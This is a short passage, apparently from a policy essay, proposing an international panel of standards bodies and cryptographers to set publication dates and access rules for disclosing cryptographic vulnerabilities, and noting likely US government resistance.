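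A small panel could do better if it included civilian standards bodies and independent cryptographers from several countries. It could decide who should receive the technical evidence without seeing the working attack method. It could also set a date for publishing each finding and require anyone who wanted a delay to justify it. The US government would probably resist giving foreigners a say over secrets held by American companies. It could still set publication dates on its own and tell allied cyber agencies which algorithms are affected without showing them the attack.
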